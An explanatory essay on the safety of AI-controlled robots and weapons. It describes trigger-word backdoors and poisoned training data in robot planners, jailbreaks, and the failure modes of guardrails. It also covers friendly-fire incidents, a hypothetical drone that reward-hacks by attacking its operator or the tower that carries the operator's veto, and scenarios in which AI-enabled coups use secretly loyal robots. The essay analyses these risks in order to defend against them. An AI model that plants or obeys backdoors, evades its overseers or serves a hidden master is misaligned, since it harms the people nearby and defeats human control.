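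The researchers tested seven open models, each with two trigger words. The models produced 97.3% to 100% of the steps in the harmful plan when a trigger was present. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of their output was free of those steps. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The researchers could not test commercial models this way.

They also ran the tampered planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base. They asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The robot's plan was to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. IROS 2026, a conference on intelligent robots, accepted the work. Koetsier (2026) reported it in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, though the robot was not a humanoid. The demonstration shows that a real machine can carry out the harmful plan, but a single trial doesn't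 give a success rate.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A buyer who tests a kitchen robot by asking for coffee is unlikely to say a made-up trigger word, and the robot's ordinary work would not reveal the backdoor either. Al Nahian and colleagues compared tampered and untampered versions of five models on six simulated household tasks, such as reading a book or switching on a light. On average, the tampered versions did slightly better. Llama-2-7B had a success rate of 70.7% with the backdoor and 68.8% without it.

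Inspecting the large model would reveal nothing, because the attacker never changed it. Many existing detection methods look for one word with an unusually strong effect, and the researchers expect these methods to be less reliable against the versions they trained with 10 and 20 trigger words.

Their results do suggest a better test. In the version with 10 triggers, a different odd word in the same position set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. Suppose a tester adds random words to 100 requests and each has a 2.5% chance of setting off the backdoor. The chance of seeing at least one harmful plan is

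1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The tester could do this safely by reading the robot's plans without letting it move. The calculation assumes that the misfires are independent, and a more careful attacker might make them rarer. Still, testing with nonsense words takes little effort and is much more likely to find this backdoor than another hundred requests for coffee.

### Models that go straight to movement

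A vision-language-action model may not write a plan, so there may be no step such as "cut hand" to make the harm easy to recognise. It usually learns by imitating people who steer a robot, and imitation alone does not teach it when to refuse.

A robot run by a language model inherits weaknesses from that model, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's attack, which adds a computed string of text to the instruction. The string pushes the model towards a movement the attacker has chosen, and the request doesn't have to mention harm.

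The attacker needs access to the model's internal numbers to compute the string. This is an obstacle with a closed model, but anybody can download an open one such as OpenVLA. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that such a string often works for only one instruction, so the attacker has to compute a new one for the next.

Attackers may find it easier to tamper with a robot's training data. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot, according to Li and colleagues. Developers also fine-tune models on demonstrations from sources that may be unvetted. A developer who downloads such data has to trust everyone who contributed to it.

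Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, used tampered demonstrations to create a backdoor that looks like clumsiness. The trigger is an ordinary phrase at the start of the request, such as "From the robot's perspective". The robot then closes its gripper too early, grasps beside the object, lets go too early, or puts the object down in the wrong place. The attacker chooses the size and direction of the error in advance. The researchers count the attack as successful only if

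‖d − Δ‖₁ < γ

Here d is the distance and direction from the target to the gripper when it opens or closes, Δ is the error the attacker chose, and γ is the tolerance. The attack succeeds only if the robot misses the object in the chosen way. In one example, only 23 actions in the whole movement differed from normal. Liu and colleagues report that the method worked reliably in simulations and on real robots, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

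A robot that releases a sponge five centimetres short of the counter does no harm, but if it is carrying a pan of hot oil, it could burn the person standing there. An investigator would probably record the burn as a malfunction, because robots also drop things when no one has attacked them. To find the real cause, the investigator would need a record of the exact instruction and would have to repeat the task with and without the opening phrase.

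### The same movement over a mug and over a hand

It is hard to give a robot a list of forbidden actions because the same movement can be useful or harmful. Barez (2026) explains in *AI robots can go rogue* that when a robot pours from a kettle, the tilt, the flow and the path of the kettle are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can refuse to give anyone a bomb recipe, but a kitchen robot that refused to pour would be useless, and if it always poured when asked, it would eventually hurt someone.

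In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, Robey, Ravichandran, Barez and colleagues (2026) say that people can trick AI-driven robots into unsafe actions. They argue for "context-aware safety", which means several layers of protection that take the situation into account.

Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises recommendations that developers should write clearer rules into the system prompt, put safety checks at several stages between the request and the movement, and train models on data that includes information about safety.

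The first recommendation is probably the weakest protection against a jailbreak, because the rules in a system prompt go to the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. That model may fail to follow them, just as it failed to follow its safety training. The film-script requests in the RoboPAIR experiments also worked by supplying a false context. A robot that relies on the speaker's account of the situation is easy to mislead, so a context-aware check should give more weight to sensor data than to the user's story.

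Zhang's team had already tried two defences on a smaller model, and each helped mainly against one method. A check that compared the model's words with its commands cut the success rate of attacks that exploit a mismatch between them from 36% to 21%. It barely affected reworded requests, whose success rate fell from 60% to 58%, because the model agrees to these in words and its commands match. Extra training on experience in a virtual environment lowered the success rate of reworded requests to 49%, but raised that of role play from 40% to 46%.

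Barez prefers protection that works even when the AI model is wrong. He proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake.

### Turning safety rules into checks on a plan

RoboGuard, a guardrail by members of the team behind RoboPAIR, checks a finished plan before the robot moves. It starts with general rules, such as not harming people, and a description of the present scene. A language model turns these into exact conditions for that scene. For the kettle, a condition could be

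G(hand under spout → ¬pour)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The whole line means that at every step, if a hand is under the spout, the robot must not pour. Engineers use this notation, called linear temporal logic, to describe what may happen in a sequence of events.

An ordinary program then reads the plan one action at a time and keeps track of the situation. If the plan is to lift the kettle, move it over the table and pour, the program checks at the third action whether a hand is under the spout. If so, the plan breaks the condition and the guardrail blocks it. The program does not interpret language, so no wording can change how it checks a plan. The check is also the same whether the plan came from a jailbreak, a backdoor or a mistake.

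Taheri and colleagues tested several guardrails with GPT-4o, including the existing RoboGuard and SafePlan and their own RuleGraph. They also tested a simple judge, a language model that reads the whole plan and asks for changes. The tests used 70 harmful instructions based on RoboGuard's test set and 97 longer ones that the team wrote, most of which mixed a harmful step with legitimate work. The team repeated the test on the 70 instructions with an attacker who could see each system's internal decisions and reword the instructions.

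| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Same, with an informed attacker | Attacks that succeeded in longer instructions | Longer instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.57% | not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Simple judge | 4.29% | 5.71% | 14.43% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 10% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 8.57% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

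All the guardrails stopped most attacks, so having one mattered much more than which one it was. On the short instructions, RoboGuard let through four of 70 attacks and the simple judge let through three, so RoboGuard's formal logic showed no advantage there. RoboGuard did better than the judge on the longer instructions. When a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replaced GPT-4o, RoboGuard let through seven of the 70 attacks.

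The last column measures usefulness. In one instruction, the user asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. SafePlan rejected the whole instruction, including the harmless part. RuleGraph splits an instruction into parts, drops the dangerous ones and plans the rest. Owners are more likely to leave a guardrail on if it doesn't cancel a whole job over one bad step.

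RuleGraph's perfect scores call for some caution, since its inventors ran the comparison and wrote the longer instructions. Even with no successes in 70 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. RuleGraph also needs many calls to a language model, because it writes, checks and revises a separate plan for each relevant rule, while RoboGuard needs only one call to write its conditions. The extra time may not matter before the robot clears a table, but it would matter if the robot had to react to someone stepping in front of it.

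### When the guardrail has the wrong rule or the wrong scene

Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in these tests did so because the language model had written a wrong condition. In the oven example, it wrote a rule against switching the oven off, although the danger was in leaving it on. In another case, the instruction was to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet. The model wrote a rule against switching the detector off but not against removing it, and added a requirement that the detector end up on the closet shelf, which was the attacker's goal. The checking program enforced these conditions as written.

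A person could review such conditions in advance for a warehouse where the layout rarely changes. In a home, the guardrail has to generate new conditions whenever the scene changes, and few owners could read them.

In these tests, the guardrails also received a written description of the scene, but a robot in a kitchen has to produce that description from its own sensors. If the camera does not detect the child's hand behind the mug, the condition about hands has no effect, even though it is correct.

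Either kind of error can let a harmful plan through. Suppose the conditions are wrong for 5.71% of harmful plans, RoboGuard's failure rate on the short instructions, and the sensors independently miss the hazard in 5% of cases. The guardrail then stops 0.9429 × 0.95, or about 89.6%, of the harmful plans and lets through 10.4%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher in a cluttered kitchen. An attacker could also raise it with printed patterns that mislead a model's vision, which Li and colleagues describe.

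Barez's protected zones depend on sensors too, since the robot has to detect a person before it can keep its arms away from them. These sensors can be simpler because they only need to measure distance, not identify a kettle.

Taheri and colleagues describe a filter for vision-language-action models that changes the robot's path only when a collision is about to happen. It represents the gripper and nearby obstacles as simple rounded shapes. It could keep the arm from hitting a child, but it would not stop the robot from pouring boiling water on the child's hand while keeping the arm clear of the child.

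## Automatic weapons that hit their own side

A household robot can usually wait a few seconds while a guardrail checks its plan, but the crew of an air-defence weapon may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. Armed forces have used automated weapons for decades, and official inquiries have examined some cases in which these weapons killed people on their own side. In two well-documented cases, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers in 2007 and an American missile battery shot down a British aircraft in 2003.

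### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the Lohatla training centre in South Africa's Northern Cape. They were twin-barrelled 35 mm guns of a type made by Oerlikon. Their crews were firing live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the row. Nine soldiers died and 15 others were injured. Defence minister Lekota gave this account to parliament (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007).

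One of the first press reports, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described a computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. Lekota instead described a single burst of less than a second, although the sources disagree about its length. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) gives one-eighth of a second, which is hard to believe because a gun this size would have had to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

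The gun had two modes. In electric mode, a computer let the barrels move only within preset boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aimed the gun and clamped the barrels in position. According to Lekota, all eight guns were in manual mode that day, so the crew was relying on the clamp rather than the computer to keep the gun on target.

People nevertheless suspected the software. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during earlier firing trials, eventually knocking down the steel poles meant to stop it swinging. He had also heard that Oerlikon, the maker, warned against controlling this model fully automatically. South Africa automated the guns anyway, without Oerlikon's help, because it was under an arms embargo. Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence* thought a mechanical failure more likely.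 He suggested that a jammed shell had gone off and sent the turret spinning, and called the accident "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

The army's board of inquiry blamed a different mechanical failure. It found a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever that, judging by its name, selects hand or motor drive. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police ruled out a software fault too, according to Engelbrecht.

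The mechanical explanation is better supported, since about a fifth of the guns had broken pins. But the published findings identify the part that failed without explaining what force swung the gun round. The army did not publish the full report when it was finished (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008), so outsiders could not check how the board had ruled out software. An opposition party was still demanding the report's release under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha Report*).

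Young also said the gun's end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a chosen arc, appeared to be missing. They would have blocked the swing and disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, this simple mechanical part could have saved the nine soldiers whether a broken pin or a software error caused the swing. The board found no human negligence, but Young was sure there had been some.

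### How a Patriot battery mistook a Tornado for a missile

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several failures on both the British and American sides.

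The first was a **misclassification**. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and therefore threatens the battery. The classification was based partly on how the aircraft was flying. The criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

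The **identification signal** also failed. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which replies automatically to a radio signal from friendly forces. The Patriot battery sent an encrypted signal and got no answer. The board thought the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The ground crew had found it working before take-off. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

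The computer treated the lack of a reply as one more sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF (identification friend or foe) system would not reply either. The board concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the shooting.

The crew also had **little outside information**. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The crew, not the computer, launched the missile.

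The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had followed their rules for self-defence, but the board also criticised those rules as too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

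Trusting an alarm is sensible only if most alarms are real. Suppose friendly aircraft fly past a battery 20,000 times and the computer mistakes one flight in 2,000 for a missile, producing ten false alarms. If the enemy fires one real anti-radiation missile and the computer detects it, ten of the eleven alarms are false, even though the computer is right about 99.95% of friendly flights. These numbers are invented, but they show why the board wanted criteria that fitted Iraq's weapons. Broad criteria produce more false alarms, while the likelihood of a real attack stays the same.

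In early April 2003, a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. The British inquiry did not cover that case, so its findings about the Tornado may not apply. In automatic mode, a Patriot's computer launches missiles unless the crew stops it.

### Why a human veto can come too late

A weapon can involve a person in two different ways. If it needs approval, it does not fire until someone agrees. If the person has only a veto, it fires unless someone objects in time. The veto works only if

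t_notice + t_check + t_act < T

T is the time between the alarm and the launch. The other terms are the times the operator needs to notice the alarm, check whether it is correct, and stop the weapon.

In the example below, a battery is in automatic mode, with the same one-minute window as in the Tornado case and the same indirect connection to headquarters. All the times except that minute are made up.

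| Step | Time needed | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and read the screen | 5 s | 5 s |
| Send the identification signal and wait for a reply | 5 s | 10 s |
| Reach headquarters through the neighbouring battery | 25 s | 35 s |
| Headquarters compares the track with its flight plans | 30 s | 65 s |
| The answer comes back and the operator stops the launch | 10 s | 75 s |

The operator learns that the aircraft is friendly and presses the veto button 15 seconds after the missile has launched. With a direct link to headquarters, the third and fifth steps might take 5 seconds each, which would reduce the total to 50 seconds. The operator would then veto the launch with 10 seconds to spare.

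An operator can press a button in about a second, and most of the time in the table is spent finding out whether to press it. An operator who didn't call headquarters could object after ten seconds, but would know only what the computer's screen showed. On that night in Kuwait, the screen showed a missile flying straight at the battery and an aircraft identification check that had received no reply. Faster reactions would not have helped the crew much without better information.

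Requiring the crew's approval protects friendly aircraft when the crew runs out of time, because the weapon does not fire. But not firing leaves the crew exposed if the missile is real, so a crew in doubt has a strong reason to fire, particularly if it was trained to trust the system. The Tornado's case is evidence for this, since the Patriot crew had the final decision and still acted on the computer's mistake.

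People at Lohatla had far less time to intervene. By Lekota's account, the burst lasted less than a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal they are expecting, and longer to understand that a gun is pointing the wrong way. Hosken and colleagues describe an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun and failed, although the official account contradicts other parts of their story.

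For a weapon this fast, people have to set the limits before it fires. End-stops limit how far a gun can turn. For the Patriot, narrower criteria or flight routes that took account of the batteries' positions would have set such limits. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would reveal a broken IFF while the crew still had time to follow the procedure for flying without one.

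### A drone boat that overturned its tow

Some automated weapons and military vehicles endanger their own side without firing. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The unmanned vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, leaving the captain in the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

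A preliminary investigation found that the drone boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", a Navy spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that BlackSea Technologies had built the boat. It also described a second accident a few weeks later, in which one drone boat stalled during a test and another rammed it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water while officials were trying to fix a software fault. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. The source said part of the problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate software that was supposed to steer them. The Pentagon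 then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris defended its product, and neither the Navy nor the boats' makers would comment on the accidents.

Like a worker inside a factory robot's cell, the support boat's captain was close to a machine that was supposed to be inactive but could still receive a command. Layne recommends a lock that keeps a factory robot's power off while someone is inside the cell, and a similar lock would suit a boat under tow. A physical switch that disconnected the engine would have kept it from responding to a command from either a person or a program.

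### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known story about a weapon turning on its own side describes something that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator gave the final "go" or "no-go" for each attack.

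According to the society's report of the talk, reproduced in Willison (2023), training had "reinforced" the drone's preference for destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's "no-go" decisions as interference and attacked the operator. PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* reports that Hamilton then described a second stage, in which the drone was trained not to kill the operator and instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

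The story spread widely as an account of a real test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction that the society added on 2 June 2023. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and would not need to in order to see the problem. His story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way, but we can check the reasoning behind it with a little arithmetic.

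Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys and there are ten sites. The operator vetoes three of them. A drone that obeys scores 70 points, while one that silences the operator and destroys all ten sites scores 100. If nothing else affects the score, training that rewards points favours silencing the operator.

The developers might then subtract 50 points for killing the operator, which would reduce the score for doing so to 50, less than the score for obeying. Destroying the tower would still score 100 because the penalty applies only to killing the operator. The developers could penalize that too, but the drone would still gain 30 points by blocking the veto in any other way.

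The drone in the story has this incentive only because it is allowed to fire unless it receives a "no-go", a detail that retellings usually leave out. If it needed a "go" for every attack, destroying the tower would leave it without permission to attack anything, and it would score zero. It would then have an incentive to keep its operator alive and in contact, though it might still have a reason to mislead the operator into approving more attacks.

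Another remedy is to also give the drone 10 points for holding fire when told to. It would then score 100 by obeying and would gain nothing by attacking the operator or the tower. But the drone may provoke vetoes to earn points, for example by proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse.

The drone would also have to be capable enough to work out that it was losing points because of the operator and that the operator's messages came through the tower, or else find the attack by trial and error in a simulation that allowed it. The inquiries into the gun, the missile battery and the drone boats found nothing like this. Those weapons broke, misidentified a target or received a stray command.

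### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on automated weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. One of its purposes is to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful.

The 2023 version requires these weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone that has searched for a radar site for longer than its commander planned must stop or get instructions from an operator, rather than keep searching until it finds something that resembles a radar.

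This rule would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew wanted to destroy an object approaching their battery, and the missile did so promptly and in the right place, but the object had been misidentified. Because the rule judges a weapon by its commander's intentions, it also gives no protection against a commander who deliberately turns armed robots on a civilian population.

The directive also defines a category of operator-supervised weapons, which choose and attack targets themselves while a person watches. The operator must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The directive does not set a minimum time for this veto. As in the Patriot example, whether the operator can use it in time depends on how fast the weapon acts and how quickly the operator can check a target.

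Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot.

Military planning is moving towards supervision of this kind. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new version of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts today's systems, in which a human starts each action, with future ones in which AI starts the action and humans monitor it. It also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Humans would then veto actions instead of approving them, and would have less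 time to do so. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, which describes present practice and doesn't conflict with the doctrine's future plans.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest available. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the directive's definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The difference matters for weapons like the Patriot, which needs its crew's approval to fire in one mode but gives them only a veto in another.

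In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks of any changes, and warned that a foreign adversary could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded too quickly. An adversary who knew a weapon's classification criteria might not have to hack it. If the criteria were as broad as the Patriot's in 2003, jamming the identification signal of an aircraft coming in to land might be enough.

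## Police and military robots and whom they obey

The gun at Lohatla and the Patriot battery in Kuwait killed people their operators had not meant to hit. A police or military robot can also hit the person its operator chose, and whether that is a crime or a rescue depends on who gives the order. Few armed ground robots exist so far, and the first robot an American police force used to kill someone was a bomb-disposal machine.

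### The Dallas robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers during a demonstration in Dallas, Texas. After a 45-minute gun battle, police sent a robot towards him carrying a pound (about 450 g) of C4 explosive and detonated it, killing him. KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that the police chief, David Brown, said he decided to do this because negotiations had failed. A grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

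The robot made no decisions, because such machines are not autonomous. A person steers them from a distance, watching through a camera (Fortune, 2016). Brown also needed officers willing to prepare the explosive and drive the robot.

The department had apparently never planned to use the robot as a weapon. According to MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*, the robot came from a federal programme that passes surplus military equipment to the police, and the 12 pages of training material that the department released do not mention arming it. Brown said his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes". A count of a police force's armed robots is therefore of little use to citizens, because officers can quickly arm an unarmed one.

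### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

San Francisco debated the question in advance because a California law, AB 481, required police to list their military-type equipment and its uses (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). On 29 November 2022, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to approve a policy that let police use remote-controlled robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. Police chief William Scott called such use "a last resort option" in the department's statement, *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

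A week later, after protests, the supervisors temporarily banned deadly force by robots and sent the question back to a committee. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who changed sides, had grown uncomfortable with the precedent that allowing it would set for other cities, according to POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes the second vote as unanimous, but San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* reports it as 8 to 3.

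San Francisco police had to publish their plan and win a vote before using it, which gave residents a chance to object. In Dallas, nobody outside the police had that chance until the man was dead. The San Francisco supervisors had time for discussion because they were deciding on a general rule, although supporters of the policy could rightly say that police facing a gunman cannot wait for a committee.

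### Patrol robots and military humanoids in 2026

The police robots on the streets in 2026 mostly watch people and give them instructions. In the Chinese city of Hangzhou, traffic robots tell cyclists to stay behind the stop line and pedestrians to cross properly. According to police figures in LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026), they have deterred over 230,000 traffic offences since 1 May. NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* reports that the Bantian area has opened a robotic police station with humanoids, robot dogs and drones, and that the authorities intend the machines to assist officers, not replace them.

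Dubai's police have shown a driverless patrol vehicle that recognises faces and number plates. According to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, it alerts the operations room when it detects a suspected crime, and human officers respond. The article doesn't mention a weapon, but even an unarmed robot can help whoever decides who is wanted to find those people.

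In the United States, the news organisation Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026), whose title suggests that their popularity has declined. The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* reports that Ivan Sun, a professor at the University of Delaware, expects police robots to use force and join high-speed chases. Police robots in current use are a long way from this.

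Armies' plans for robots are ahead of their use of them. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on military humanoids, and found no evidence that China had given an armed one to an operational unit. The report, carried by The Indian Express as *From dance floor to war*, describes a 2025 study from a Chinese military university in which six robots in two assault teams clear a building room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers thought the equipment could exist in five to ten years, but did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire or how they would treat civilians. In Ukraine, ground robots carry supplies and retrieve casualties, while semi-autonomous drones do much of the scouting and attacking.

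The Chinese army's newspaper has suggested that humanoids could move from support to direct combat and use weapons once a human has confirmed the target, according to UNN's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat operations*. According to RMF24's *Chiny tworzą armię humanoidalnych robotów. Bezpośredni udział na polu walki*, the state arms company Norinco has shown a humanoid for guard duty that an operator can control remotely. Human confirmation gives little protection against an unlawful order, because one willing operator might confirm targets for dozens of robots.

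### Soldiers and officials who refused

A commander who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on their obedience. In many armies, soldiers have a legal duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and some refuse whether or not the law protects them. A robot might carry out an order that soldiers would refuse, so replacing soldiers with robots could remove a check on the commander's power.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument central to its case. Its main example is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The report also cites research by Naunihal Singh showing that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and by Milan Svolik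 on how even autocrats need the support of groups such as the army. It also gives the example of company whistleblowers, who make misconduct harder to hide.

In 1973, the third official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the first two officials' refusals made the dismissal a public scandal. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned the following year. A robot that refused silently, and that the president could replace with an obedient one the same afternoon, would not have had this effect.

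Suppose a plotter needs 20 officers to pass on an illegal order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If 20 identical robots replaced them, and there were also a 10% chance that their shared software would reject the order, all of them would probably respond the same way. The plotter would then have about a 90% chance that every robot obeys. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because officers also watch one another, and many join a coup once they think it will succeed. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable.

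People also obey unlawful orders, which is a serious objection to treating refusal as a safeguard. Forethought itself counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each one enough soldiers took part or stood aside for the coup to succeed. A robot built to refuse might do better than a frightened conscript, because it would not fear a court martial or want revenge for a dead comrade. However, a commander might be able to remove the reluctance of a whole robot army with a software update, which he cannot do with human soldiers.

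### Three ways to seize power with robots

Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. The simplest is to make the machines openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power quickly replaces soldiers with robots. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state. A coup in this scenario does not require anyone to plan it in advance.

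Hidden loyalty is harder to detect. A robot could appear to serve the army while working for somebody else, perhaps the head of the company that trained its AI. Forethought distinguishes this from a backdoor like the one the Binghamton researchers built, because a secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests even in situations he had not foreseen. If that company used AI to build its later models, the first secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them, and eventually to the models in military robots.

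In the report's remaining route, a few people control abilities that nobody else has. A president with sole access to the best hacking AI could break into the army's robots, disable some and use the rest to impose martial law. A company could secretly build its own force, using robots for work that would otherwise need thousands of employees who might reveal it. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At those rates, running 1,000 robots around the clock would cost $432,000 a day now and less than $24,000 later. The estimate is for general-purpose humanoids, so weapons would cost extra.

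All three routes depend on AI far more capable than what existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and the first two also require governments to put it into their armies or offices. The report describes scenarios but does not estimate how likely they are. The Reuters findings support the objection that robot armies barely exist, since the humanoids they describe are still unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. But the plotters would not need to replace a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed in barracks. Forbidding a use that nobody depends on yet, as San Francisco did, is also easier than taking robots away from an army that has already dismissed the soldiers they replaced.

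### How a commander can lose his own robots

A leader who buys obedient robots has to trust everyone who can change whom they obey. The earlier cases of home robots and humanoids show three places where someone else can gain control.

| What the person controls | What that person could do | Why the commander may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and signing keys | Send orders in the commander's name | The robots accept the orders as genuine |
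| Software updates | Change whose orders the robots accept, or delete a rule against unlawful ones | Updates arrive regularly and most are harmless |
| Training | Build in a hidden behaviour or loyalty before delivery | The robots pass their acceptance tests |

DJI's servers accepted one customer's token for thousands of other people's vacuums. If an army's servers had the same flaw, a junior technician could take control of its robots without having to persuade anyone. The commander could not count on the robots to disobey the technician, and if he had replaced his human guards with robots, he would also have lost the people who might have protected him.

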